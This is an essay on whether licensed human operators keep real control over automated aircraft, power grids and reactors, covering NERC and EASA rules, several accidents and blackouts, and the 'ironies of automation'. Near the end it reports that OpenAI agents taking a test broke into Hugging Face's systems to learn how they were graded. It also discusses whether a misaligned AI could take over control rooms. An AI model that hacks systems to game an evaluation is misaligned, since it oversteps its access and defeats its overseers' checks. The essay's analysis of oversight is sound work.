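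A month before the Colgan crash, an Airbus A320 lost both engines to a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River in New York. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that the aircraft's flight software let Captain Chesley Sullenberger pull the sidestick fully back without risk of a stall. He had final authority under section 91.3 throughout, but the NTSB found that the software also softened his last nose-up commands before the aircraft hit the water.

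The firm limits of envelope protection depend on correct sensor readings. If enough sensors or computers fail, an Airbus drops its protections in stages and gives the pilots more direct control. The harder case is when the software acts on a false reading, which raises the question of how pilots can override it. Still, envelope protection follows fixed rules, so regulators can test it far more easily than a system that has learned its behaviour from data.

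### AI in the cockpit in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FAA in writing rules for such systems. Its decisions matter in the United States because it approves Airbus designs, which the FAA then reviews for American use. EASA's 2023 AI roadmap divides systems by the part people play:

- **Level 1** systems assist a person, for example by marking hazards on a display or suggesting an action.
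- **Level 2** systems work in a team with a person. They may take some decisions themselves, under the person's direction or by working through a problem jointly.
- **Level 3** is advanced automation. At 3A a person can override the system's decisions, and at 3B nobody can.

EASA suggested that level 3B might suit emergencies in which people can no longer oversee the aircraft. Still, EASA's scale includes software that a captain with final authority could not overrule.

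The binding rules have not reached that point. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and EASA has not yet responded to public comments. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, a planning document, to Level 3 and noted that the human user may be remote or absent in some future operations.

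FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, was among the systems shown at EASA's September conference. It organises information during a difficult decision, compares the crew's options and flags what is uncertain. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. The system is roughly Level 1 and would need no change to the certificate, the captain's authority or the crew.

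The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes introducing AI gradually within the existing system for approving aircraft, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service, which engineers can test as a fixed product, from software that keeps learning in use, which may no longer behave as it did when the FAA approved it. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it. It is a plan and sets no legal limit on what AI may do on a flight deck.

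### Emergency automatic landing

The flight automation with the most authority now in service is on small aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, first approved in May 2020, takes over when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It then chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio announcements, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. An airliner's ordinary automatic landing system needs pilots to do most of these steps.

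More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Garmin Autoland, according to Daleo (2026) in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that the FAA and EASA have approved it for another business aircraft, the PC-12 PRO. By October 2026 there had been only one recorded use in a real emergency, and that case was unusual.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on oxygen masks, and the Garmin Emergency Autoland system engaged automatically. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on, contrary to early reports suggesting that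 it had rescued an incapacitated crew. They were in cloud and ice above mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The company cited section 91.3 in support of the pilots' decision and said they were ready to take manual control if the system malfunctioned.

The aircraft landed safely near Denver. The landing was close to level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, at which a machine acts unless someone stops it. The company says the pilots were paying attention and had good reasons for letting the system continue, though the company has an interest in saying so.

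Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which was false. Another pilot in the area heard one of the crew report on the emergency frequency that the aircraft had lost pressure, but the tower controller described the aircraft as having no radio and cleared it to land on any runway. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Buffalo River described the system as all-or-nothing, so the crew apparently could not resume reporting to air traffic control while Autoland flew the aircraft.

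## Grid operators: certified people above automatic control

No single crew runs the grid as one runs a reactor or an aircraft. The power stations and high-voltage lines of the eastern United States and Canada form one connected system, and many control rooms each direct part of it. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic equipment makes the fastest adjustments, and certified operators handle those that take minutes or longer.

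### Who runs the grid

NERC's standards divide the work among three roles:

- A **balancing authority** keeps generation and demand equal within its area.
- A **transmission operator** directs the lines, transformers and circuit breakers in its area, and keeps flows and voltages within limits.
- A **reliability coordinator** watches a wider region and can give orders to the other two.

One organisation may hold several roles. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds all three. NERC drafts the standards, but they are not binding in the United States until the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In February, for example, FERC approved standards on the data and models that grid planners and operators use (Federal Register, 2026).

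### The credential

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, the standard known as PER-003-2, requires organisations in these three roles to put certified system operators in every "real-time operating position" that performs reliability-related tasks. The accepted certificates depend on the role:

| Role | Required areas of competence | Accepted certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Eight, including all those below and the coordination of the wider network | Reliability |
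| Transmission operator | Transmission, emergencies, system operations, protection and control, voltage | Reliability; Balancing, Interchange and Transmission; or Transmission |
| Balancing authority | Balancing, emergencies, system operations, exchanges with neighbours | Reliability; Balancing, Interchange and Transmission; or Balancing and Interchange |

Each certificate has its own exam. According to NERC, a working group of certified operators maintains the exams with help from testing specialists. They are written tests, with no equivalent of a reactor operator's simulator session or a pilot's flight test. Another standard, PER-005-2, makes employers responsible for practical training.

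Operators renew their credentials every three years by completing continuing education, and they do not have to retake the examination. NERC has long required 200 hours for the reliability credential and 140 for the narrowest credentials, with some of those hours spent in simulations. Operators keep their credentials when they change employers. NERC can revoke a credential for cheating or for wilful or repeated violations of its standards.

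Recent changes to the programme have been administrative. In 2019 a NERC committee proposed merging the credentials into one, then asked to withdraw the proposal because a study of its effects was late. NERC (2021) closed the project. NERC (2026) scheduled a new certification database for 5 November 2026, and PJM's *DTS Update* (2026) told operators to expect no examinations from 26 October to 4 November.

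PER-003-2 is easy to audit. A company must produce a list of its operating positions, its operators' certificates and the work schedules showing who worked in each position. Failing to put a certified operator in a position is automatically a "severe" violation, the highest of NERC's four grades. But the standard sets no minimum number of positions. A reactor owner has a table of minimum crews and an airline must have two pilots, whereas a grid company could apparently merge two desks into one, halve its certified staff there and still comply.

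### Control rooms that need no certified staff

PER-003-2 does not cover power station control rooms, local distribution companies or electricity customers. It also leaves out generator dispatch centres, from which a company directs a fleet of power stations, wind farms or batteries.

PER-005-2 partly fills this last gap. It requires employers to train dispatchers who receive instructions from grid operators and turn them into specific orders for individual plants. The training must cover how their work affects the reliability of the grid. The rule does not cover dispatchers who only pass instructions on unchanged, and neither group needs a NERC certificate. Regional operators can ask for more. PJM has its own certification exam for generation, and a new version went live in October 2025, according to Hoke (2025) in *DTS Update*.

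The exemptions roughly follow an operator's ability to disturb the wider network. Alberta's future version of the standard, AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, makes this explicit by exempting operators whose lines only connect a customer, generator or battery at the end of a single path. But a dispatch centre can control as much power as a large nuclear plant produces. If a company let an AI agent do this dispatching, PER-003-2 would not require a certified person to be present.

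### Does software count as "personnel"?

The first footnote to PER-003-2, presumably written with trainees in mind, allows uncertified personnel to perform a reliability-related task only under the "direct supervision" of a certified operator stationed at the same position. That operator keeps "ultimate responsibility" for how the task is performed.

The standard does not mention software, so its application to AI has to be inferred. "Personnel" most naturally means people. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual, and control rooms have used automatic generation control for decades without treating it as uncertified personnel. On that reading, the footnote would not require direct supervision of an AI system that took over a task.

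The sentence about responsibility is broader because it covers the tasks of the position regardless of who or what performs them. A certified operator could therefore be legally responsible for the work of an AI system that the footnote does not require her to supervise and that she may not be able to control effectively.

The requirements also apply to positions rather than tasks. If a company gave all the work of one desk to software and then abolished the desk, it could argue that no operating position remained for a certified person to fill. NERC could reply that the standard is meant to make certified people responsible for control of the network, and a regulator would probably prefer that reading, but the wording does not rule out the company's argument.

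### The authority to cut off customers

The most drastic order a grid operator gives is to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the network. NERC's standards require transmission operators to have plans for this and to act when reliability is at risk. Companies that receive an operating instruction must follow it unless it is unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

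Texas came close to a statewide grid collapse on 15 February 2021, when cold weather disabled many power stations. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have begun disconnecting automatically. Operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, ordered repeated load shedding until the frequency recovered. The grid did not collapse, but millions of people lost heat and light, many for days.

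These duties belong to organisations. An older standard, PER-001, required companies to give the operators on shift the authority to act, but NERC retired it in 2017 when it reorganised its operating rules. A grid operator's authority now depends largely on her employer's procedures, whereas an airline captain's final authority comes directly from a federal regulation. Authority also does not guarantee the power to act. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, operators watched as intruders opened breakers remotely.

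### Control by time scale

How much an operator can decide depends on how quickly the grid needs an answer.

| Time scale | What acts | What it does | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays | Open breakers to isolate a short circuit or overload | Learns of it afterwards |
| Seconds | Automatic generation control | Signals power stations to raise or lower output | Watches, and can suspend it |
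| About five minutes | Economic dispatch | Calculates the cheapest mix of generation that respects the limits of the lines | Reviews or adjusts the result |
| Minutes or longer | Operators | Reroute power, call up reserves, shed load | Decides |

A balancing authority that sends a generation-control signal every 4 seconds sends 10,800 in a 12-hour shift. An operator who spent ten seconds considering each one would need 30 hours. Nobody can approve each signal, so human control consists of choosing the rule beforehand and switching it off if it goes wrong.

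At one every 5 minutes, there are only 144 economic dispatches in the same 12-hour shift. A person can approve that many, and PJM dispatchers do approve dispatch solutions before they go out. But if each solution sets the output of 300 generators, the shift produces 43,200 figures, or one per second. The operator can look for warning signs, such as an overloaded line or an implausible total, but cannot check the calculation. This is level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the machine waits for approval, although the operator approves much more than she has examined.

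### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, operators had over an hour to prevent the largest blackout in North American history, but they did not know they needed to act. The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the power company FirstEnergy. A power station near Cleveland that helped support the voltage shut down at 1:31 p.m.

At about 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working, and the operators got no message that it had failed. Two processes had tried to change the same data at once, and the program got stuck. The screens still displayed data, although some updated slowly, so the control room looked much as it would have if nothing were wrong. When a neighbouring company phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it.

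The server running the alarm program then failed, and so did its backup. Computer staff received an automatic page and restarted the equipment, but this did not restore the alarms, and the staff did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

Meanwhile, the Midwest Independent System Operator, which was responsible for monitoring the wider region, had a separate problem with its state estimator, a program that builds a picture of the network from measurements. The program had produced a bad result. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to restore the setting that made the program run every five minutes, and it was not fully working again until two minutes before the cascade.

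At 3:05 p.m. a 345-kilovolt line sagged into a tree and disconnected. According to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology, the network had still been within its limits shortly before. Two more major lines touched trees at 3:32 and 3:41. None of the three was carrying more than its rated load, but FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines around Akron began to fail. It was about 3:42 before a FirstEnergy operator realised that the computers were not showing what was happening.

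By then the most useful remedy was load shedding, but nobody ordered it. The official US-Canadian task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron would have stopped the blackout from spreading. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the task force's finding that the Ohio utility did not understand its system's deteriorating condition.

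Shortly before 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected another large line, Sammis–Star. The line had no short circuit, but its heavy load and low voltage matched the relay's settings for one. A cascade of automatic disconnections followed, and in about seven minutes some 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". This is fair, since someone had neglected the trees and someone could have asked whether the alarms worked. But the operators' mistake was also a typical case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid and miss what it fails to report. They had the authority to shed load and most of an hour to use it, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

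The task force made 46 recommendations, the first of which was to make reliability rules mandatory. NERC's standards had been voluntary until then. The task force also asked for better training and certification of operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. A later standard addresses the silent alarm failure by requiring transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that alerts their operators when the alarm system has stopped.

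### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left people much less time to act. Excessive voltage caused it, the first such case in Europe according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. At 12:32:57 p.m. the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. It lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. These generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

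That sequence took 24 seconds, long enough for a generation-control system that sends a signal every 4 seconds to send six. Spain had shunt reactors that could lower the voltage, but operators connected them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time.

Fixed-rule automation failed too. ENTSO-E's panel found that automatic load shedding, which is a remedy for too little generation, could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage further. The panel wants these automatic defences redesigned to handle fast voltage changes.

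Still, the first significant voltage swings had begun at 10:30 a.m., so operators had two hours to prepare. Some of their measures made the network more vulnerable. They damped a series of power oscillations, but this raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low. People then had to restore the network, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Human judgement mattered before and after the collapse, but only automatic equipment could have helped during those 24 seconds.

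### Data centres that vanish from the grid

American grid operators now face sudden changes in demand. On 10 July 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. Nearby data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers, which took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid without an order from any grid operator. Operators then had to bring the voltage back down.

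More events followed, some of which exceeded 1,000 megawatts and lasted only seconds, according to Cuthrell (2026) in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* counts it as only the third in NERC's history. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, says NERC issued the alert because the changes happen so fast that they leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

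NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "Essential Actions". Six concern engineering: better computer models of data centres, tests before they connect, equipment that keeps them running through a voltage dip, and recorders to show what went wrong. The seventh is mainly about operators on shift, who should have a direct line to each data centre and give it instructions before an emergency develops.

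The alert does not oblige companies to take these actions, although ReliabilityFirst's letter describes them as ones that companies "must implement". Companies did have to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC is also proposing to register the owners and operators of large data centres, according to PJM's *Compliance Update* (2026). Registration would make it possible to apply reliability standards to them, but would not by itself put a certified operator in a data centre's control room.

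### AI in grid control rooms

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It discusses the technology mainly as an aid to operators and imposes no duties. NERC's most urgent work on AI since then, including the Level 3 alert, has dealt with AI companies as customers of the grid. PER-003-2 still contains no requirement about AI in the control room.

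The power industry wants help for its grid operators. An international working group of CIGRE, an association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation for more than two years and hoped it could ease data overload and the growing mental load on operators, among other problems. John Moura, a NERC director, said in 2026 that the industry was asking system operators to work at a scale and pace their role was never designed for, according to the American Public Power Association.

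Grid companies have so far described uses for AI mostly in forecasting, search and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers demand forecasting and systems that could give operators real-time recommendations. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, generative AI software that searches and summarises equipment outage reports. PJM has also experimented with AI, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential but that realising it will take time.

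Such an adviser might have prevented the 2003 blackout. Software that detected the missing lines at 3:05 p.m. and recommended load shedding would have given FirstEnergy's operators an hour to consider it, if the software did not depend on the same failed computers. In Spain, a recommendation at 12:32:57 would have been useless unless the software could also switch the shunt reactors itself. Fast events give companies a safety reason to let software act before anyone approves, though a simple automatic switch that responds to voltage would control the reactors without AI.

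Guidance from security agencies is stricter than anything in PER-003-2. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published four principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, lists them as understanding AI, considering whether to use it at all, setting up governance, and keeping human oversight and a safe way to fail. The agencies also advise against letting language models make safety decisions for such equipment. The guidance is voluntary, so a grid company would not break a NERC standard just by ignoring it.

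## The case that licensing keeps real control with people

NERC can penalise a grid company that leaves a desk without a certified operator, whereas security agencies can only advise companies on how to use AI. Supporters of licensing argue that a company can abandon its own policy on human oversight when that policy becomes expensive, but cannot repeal a licensing rule. They also argue that the rule creates a group of people with their own reasons to use the authority it gives them.

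### Rules that regulators can enforce

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Neither reactor ran again for two years, and the NRC fined some of the operators personally. Licensed operators were on shift, but the regulator acted because they were not doing the job, and it acted before any accident occurred. It could use the same power against a company that let an AI agent run a reactor with nobody licensed at the controls. Still, the sleeping had gone on for months before the order, so enforcement is slower and less certain when operators are inattentive than when they are absent.

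The FAA can likewise ground an airline by suspending its operating certificate. The grid is harder to police, because nobody can order a grid operator like PJM to stop running the network while it hires more staff to run its control room. Regulators there rely mainly on fines, which can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

### People who answer for the result

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while both pilots were busy with their laptops. The aircraft landed safely, but the FAA revoked both pilots' certificates within a week. Supporters of licensing expect the threat of losing a license to make operators check a machine's work, even when an employer tells them to trust it.

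Medicine offers some evidence that licensing keeps control with people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Much of this use was routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices with preventing widespread irresponsible use.

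The survey is two years old, and it measured how often doctors consulted AI, not how critically they treated its answers. Doctors can also often choose whether to use a chatbot, while grid operators work with whatever their employer has installed. But the pattern is what one would expect if professionals who are accountable for their decisions were slower to delegate the serious ones.

Examinations are a further safeguard because an AI vendor, which wants operators to believe its product is reliable, does not decide whether they are competent to judge it. The reactor examination already covers how automatic systems fail, so a plant that installed an AI controller would presumably have to teach its operators how the controller could fail too. Testing is less independent after the first licence, when airlines and nuclear companies do much of it themselves. An employer that has bought software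 to save money has some reason not to set a test that makes the software look bad.

### The unions' campaign for two pilots

Licensed workers can also organise to defend the rules. Aircraft manufacturers, with support from some airlines, have proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would be alone at the controls for parts of a flight. EASA has studied the idea. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations lead a campaign against it called Safety Starts with 2.

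The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined in December 2026, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers. According to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the ITF acted under a resolution from its 2024 congress in Marrakech, where member unions represented nearly 16.5 million transport workers. The resolution opposes any future cut in crew requirements.

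The unions argue that redundancy makes flights safer. "Two pilots check each other's work, share the load when things go wrong," says ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, and one can continue if the other falls ill. If each pilot had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing during a flight, and the two risks were independent, the chance of both collapsing would be one in a trillion. A second pilot gives less protection against mistakes both are likely to make together. Both Northwest pilots were distracted at the same time, and neither pilot on Colgan 3407 reacted to the falling airspeed.

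A second argument is that two-pilot crews maintain the supply of skilled captains. *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF's campaign page, points out that first officers learn to be captains by sitting beside one. An airline that removed the second pilot from part of the flight would save money now but might have less experienced captains in ten years. The unions do not reject AI, but they want it to support a crew of two and want workers involved in deciding how to introduce it.

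An obvious objection is that the unions have jobs at stake, as they openly acknowledge. The ITF warns on its page, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower," and describes smaller flight crews as the start of job cuts across aviation. A union with that fear would probably oppose a reduced crew even if it were safe. ALPA once argued that new airliners needed a third crew member, but a presidential task force rejected that argument in 1981. Flying has become much safer since then with crews of two.

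Because unions have a stake in the outcome, a union's statement that a change is dangerous is weak evidence by itself. So is a manufacturer's statement that the new aircraft it hopes to sell is safe. The evidence on workload, incapacitation and errors has to settle the matter. But the unions' self-interest also helps the case for licensing, because a rule lasts longer if somebody with money and expertise has a reason to defend it. Passengers benefit from a second pilot too, but few will read a proposed amendment to section 121.385.

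Unions defend jobs most readily, so a rule that let software refuse a captain's orders might meet less resistance than a plan to remove the first officer. There are also far fewer reactor and grid operators than pilots, and they appear to have no campaign as large as the pilots'.

### Qantas flight 72

Pilots' defenders can point to cases in which automation created the danger. One occurred on 7 October 2008, on a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers, nine cabin crew and three pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), is the official account.

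At 12:40 p.m., while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of the three units that supply its computers with flight data began sending intermittent false readings. The unit's processor was probably mislabeling one measurement as another. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false.

Some of the false readings were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control computers need this figure to prevent a stall. They compared the readings from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as a valid reading.

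That happened at 12:42, and the computers pushed the nose down as though the wing were at too steep an angle. Their command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick and later said the aircraft did not respond at first. It dropped 650 feet before the crew brought it back to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers pushed the nose down again, less steeply, and the aircraft lost about 400 feet.

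The pilots did not know why the aircraft had dived and thought it might dive again. They asked to divert to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and declared a full emergency when they learned how badly people were hurt. They landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The ATSB called the crew's responses "timely and appropriate".

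Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the flight-control system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw, and the maker of the data unit had not identified this kind of fault either. The pilots therefore had no instructions for their situation and had to decide for themselves how far to trust the aircraft. This is the best argument for having a licensed person on board, because designers can automate responses only to failures they have thought of.

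The repair also involved pilots. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling the fault and later redesigned the software. Pilots can adopt a new procedure while engineers are still testing a permanent fix. The data fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December without causing a dive. That does not prove the procedure worked, because the unit on flight 72 had behaved the same way in 2006 without causing a dive.

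Still, Flight 72 is weaker evidence of a rescue than it first appears. The ATSB judged it very unlikely that the software flaw could have led to a worse outcome, and each false command was brief. The captain had full legal authority over the aircraft, but for a moment it did not respond to his controls. The flight is better evidence that human judgement helps after an unforeseen failure than that people can override software as it acts.

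Such cases are also a biased sample, because a successful rescue makes the news and a pilot disconnecting a system that was working properly usually does not. The ITF accompanied its campaign with a film of accounts in which the second pilot made the difference between a safe landing and disaster. A film of selected rescues cannot show how often pilots create a danger themselves, as the captain of Colgan 3407 did.

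Rates are more informative than individual cases. Flight 72 was the only known case of this flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s. If pilots made a comparably dangerous, needless intervention more than once in 28 million hours, they would do more harm than they could prevent by handling this one flaw perfectly. But pilots also handle many other problems, most of which never become public, such as when a first officer notices that the captain has entered the wrong altitude. The publicly known cases therefore leave out much of the good and much of the harm that pilots do, and cannot show which is greater.

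### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to expect people to stay in charge. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption and their spread through the economy. A laboratory can invent methods faster without removing the obstacles to the later stages. They expect people and organisations to hold most of the control, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

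Safety is one of the main obstacles. Their earlier work describes "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on AI in highly consequential tasks, many of them enforced by regulators (quoted at length in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a critical reply from the AI Futures Project). One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

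Radiology is another example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan replies in his lecture slides that the profession is expected to grow for decades, and not because of any known skill at which radiologists beat AI. The legal need for a licensed doctor could be part of the reason. Narayanan himself tentatively suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

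Slow adoption gives regulators time to learn, but it does not always reflect good judgement. Air traffic control, another example in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology because its institutions find it hard to change, even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise are plain.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they regard institutions as a source of stability. But they criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology always to adapt to them, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By that reasoning, a two-pilot rule deserves support for as long as the second pilot makes flying safer.

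In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control AI. This makes binding rules more attractive than voluntary ones, and gives reason to doubt that a company will be careful where the rules leave it free to choose, as PER-003-2 does with software at a grid operator's desk.

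### From legal authority to AI takeover

These ideas can support a further conclusion, that automating a licensed job does not make an AI takeover any easier:

1. The law gives licensed people authority over the controls.
2. Handing them better software does not transfer that authority.
3. A misaligned AI would therefore face the same obstacle as before: people who are entitled to refuse it and switch it off.
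4. So the spread of AI in these control rooms brings a takeover no closer.

No prominent author seems to have made this whole argument in print. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, arguing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design, and that people can control AI without first solving the alignment problem. But they do not base that conclusion on operator licences. The unions argue about accidents and jobs, not AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki present a general version of the argument, in which people remain in control because they write the laws and authorise the systems, but their aim is to answer it.

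Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. They do not think a person must approve every action. Narrow permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can handle part of the oversight. A licensing law guarantees none of these, and experiments on attention and skill suggest that automation can erode an operator's ability to intervene.

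Even so, at the same level of automation, a control room that must have a licensed person in it is probably harder for an AI system to seize than one that may be empty, because someone there might notice and has the authority to act. But *Takeover Not Required* describes a fear about what happens as automation increases, so the relevant comparison is between today's control room and a future one under the same law. Suppose an AI agent comes to dispatch 300 generators every five minutes, and the staff who knew how to do it have retired. The certified operator may still lawfully switch the agent off, but she would then have to dispatch the generators herself.

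## The case that licensed operators become a formality

An operator who can switch an AI agent off but cannot do its work has legal authority but little effective control. Critics of human oversight describe four ways licensed operators could end up in this position, each with a different failure. The operator may mishandle an emergency because she is out of practice. She may take the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. Her presence may help poor software win approval. Or her organisation may stop needing her, so that her decisions no longer change much.

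### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operators mostly watch the automatic system and take manual control when it goes wrong.

Taking manual control requires practised skill. When an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argues that years of only watching the process can turn an experienced operator back into a novice. Her clumsy corrections then make the fault harder to diagnose, because she can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from what she has just done. Something has usually gone wrong before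 she steps in, so she needs more skill than normal even though hers has declined.

An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

Monitoring a computer is also hard, and fading attention is only part of the reason. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than people do. The operator cannot redo the calculation in time, so she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, using the human judgement that the company has already found inadequate for those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A grid operator approving a five-minute dispatch is in much the same position.

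Practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers rejected that idea, time on a simulator. The exercises that reactor operators must repeat every year or two are close to what she wanted. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and the simulator used to train the Three Mile Island crew could not reproduce the one they faced. Other licence conditions help less. For example, reactor operators can count shifts spent watching towards the number they need to keep their licences active.

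Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills the first had relied on. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. A new system could therefore look safer in its first ten years than in its next ten, although both generations held the same licence.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of how far engineers had solved these problems, found that machines had become faster and more reliable since 1983 but that the ironies remained. Reliability can make the problem worse, since operators get less practice when the machine rarely fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training. Her argument therefore supports investing more in licensed operators, which companies that automated to save money would not welcome.

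Operators sometimes try to preserve their skills without being asked. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control. The title compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

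Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. Elish points to decisions by people further from the controls. The equipment whose blockage set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. They had also had workers test valves in a way that cut corners.

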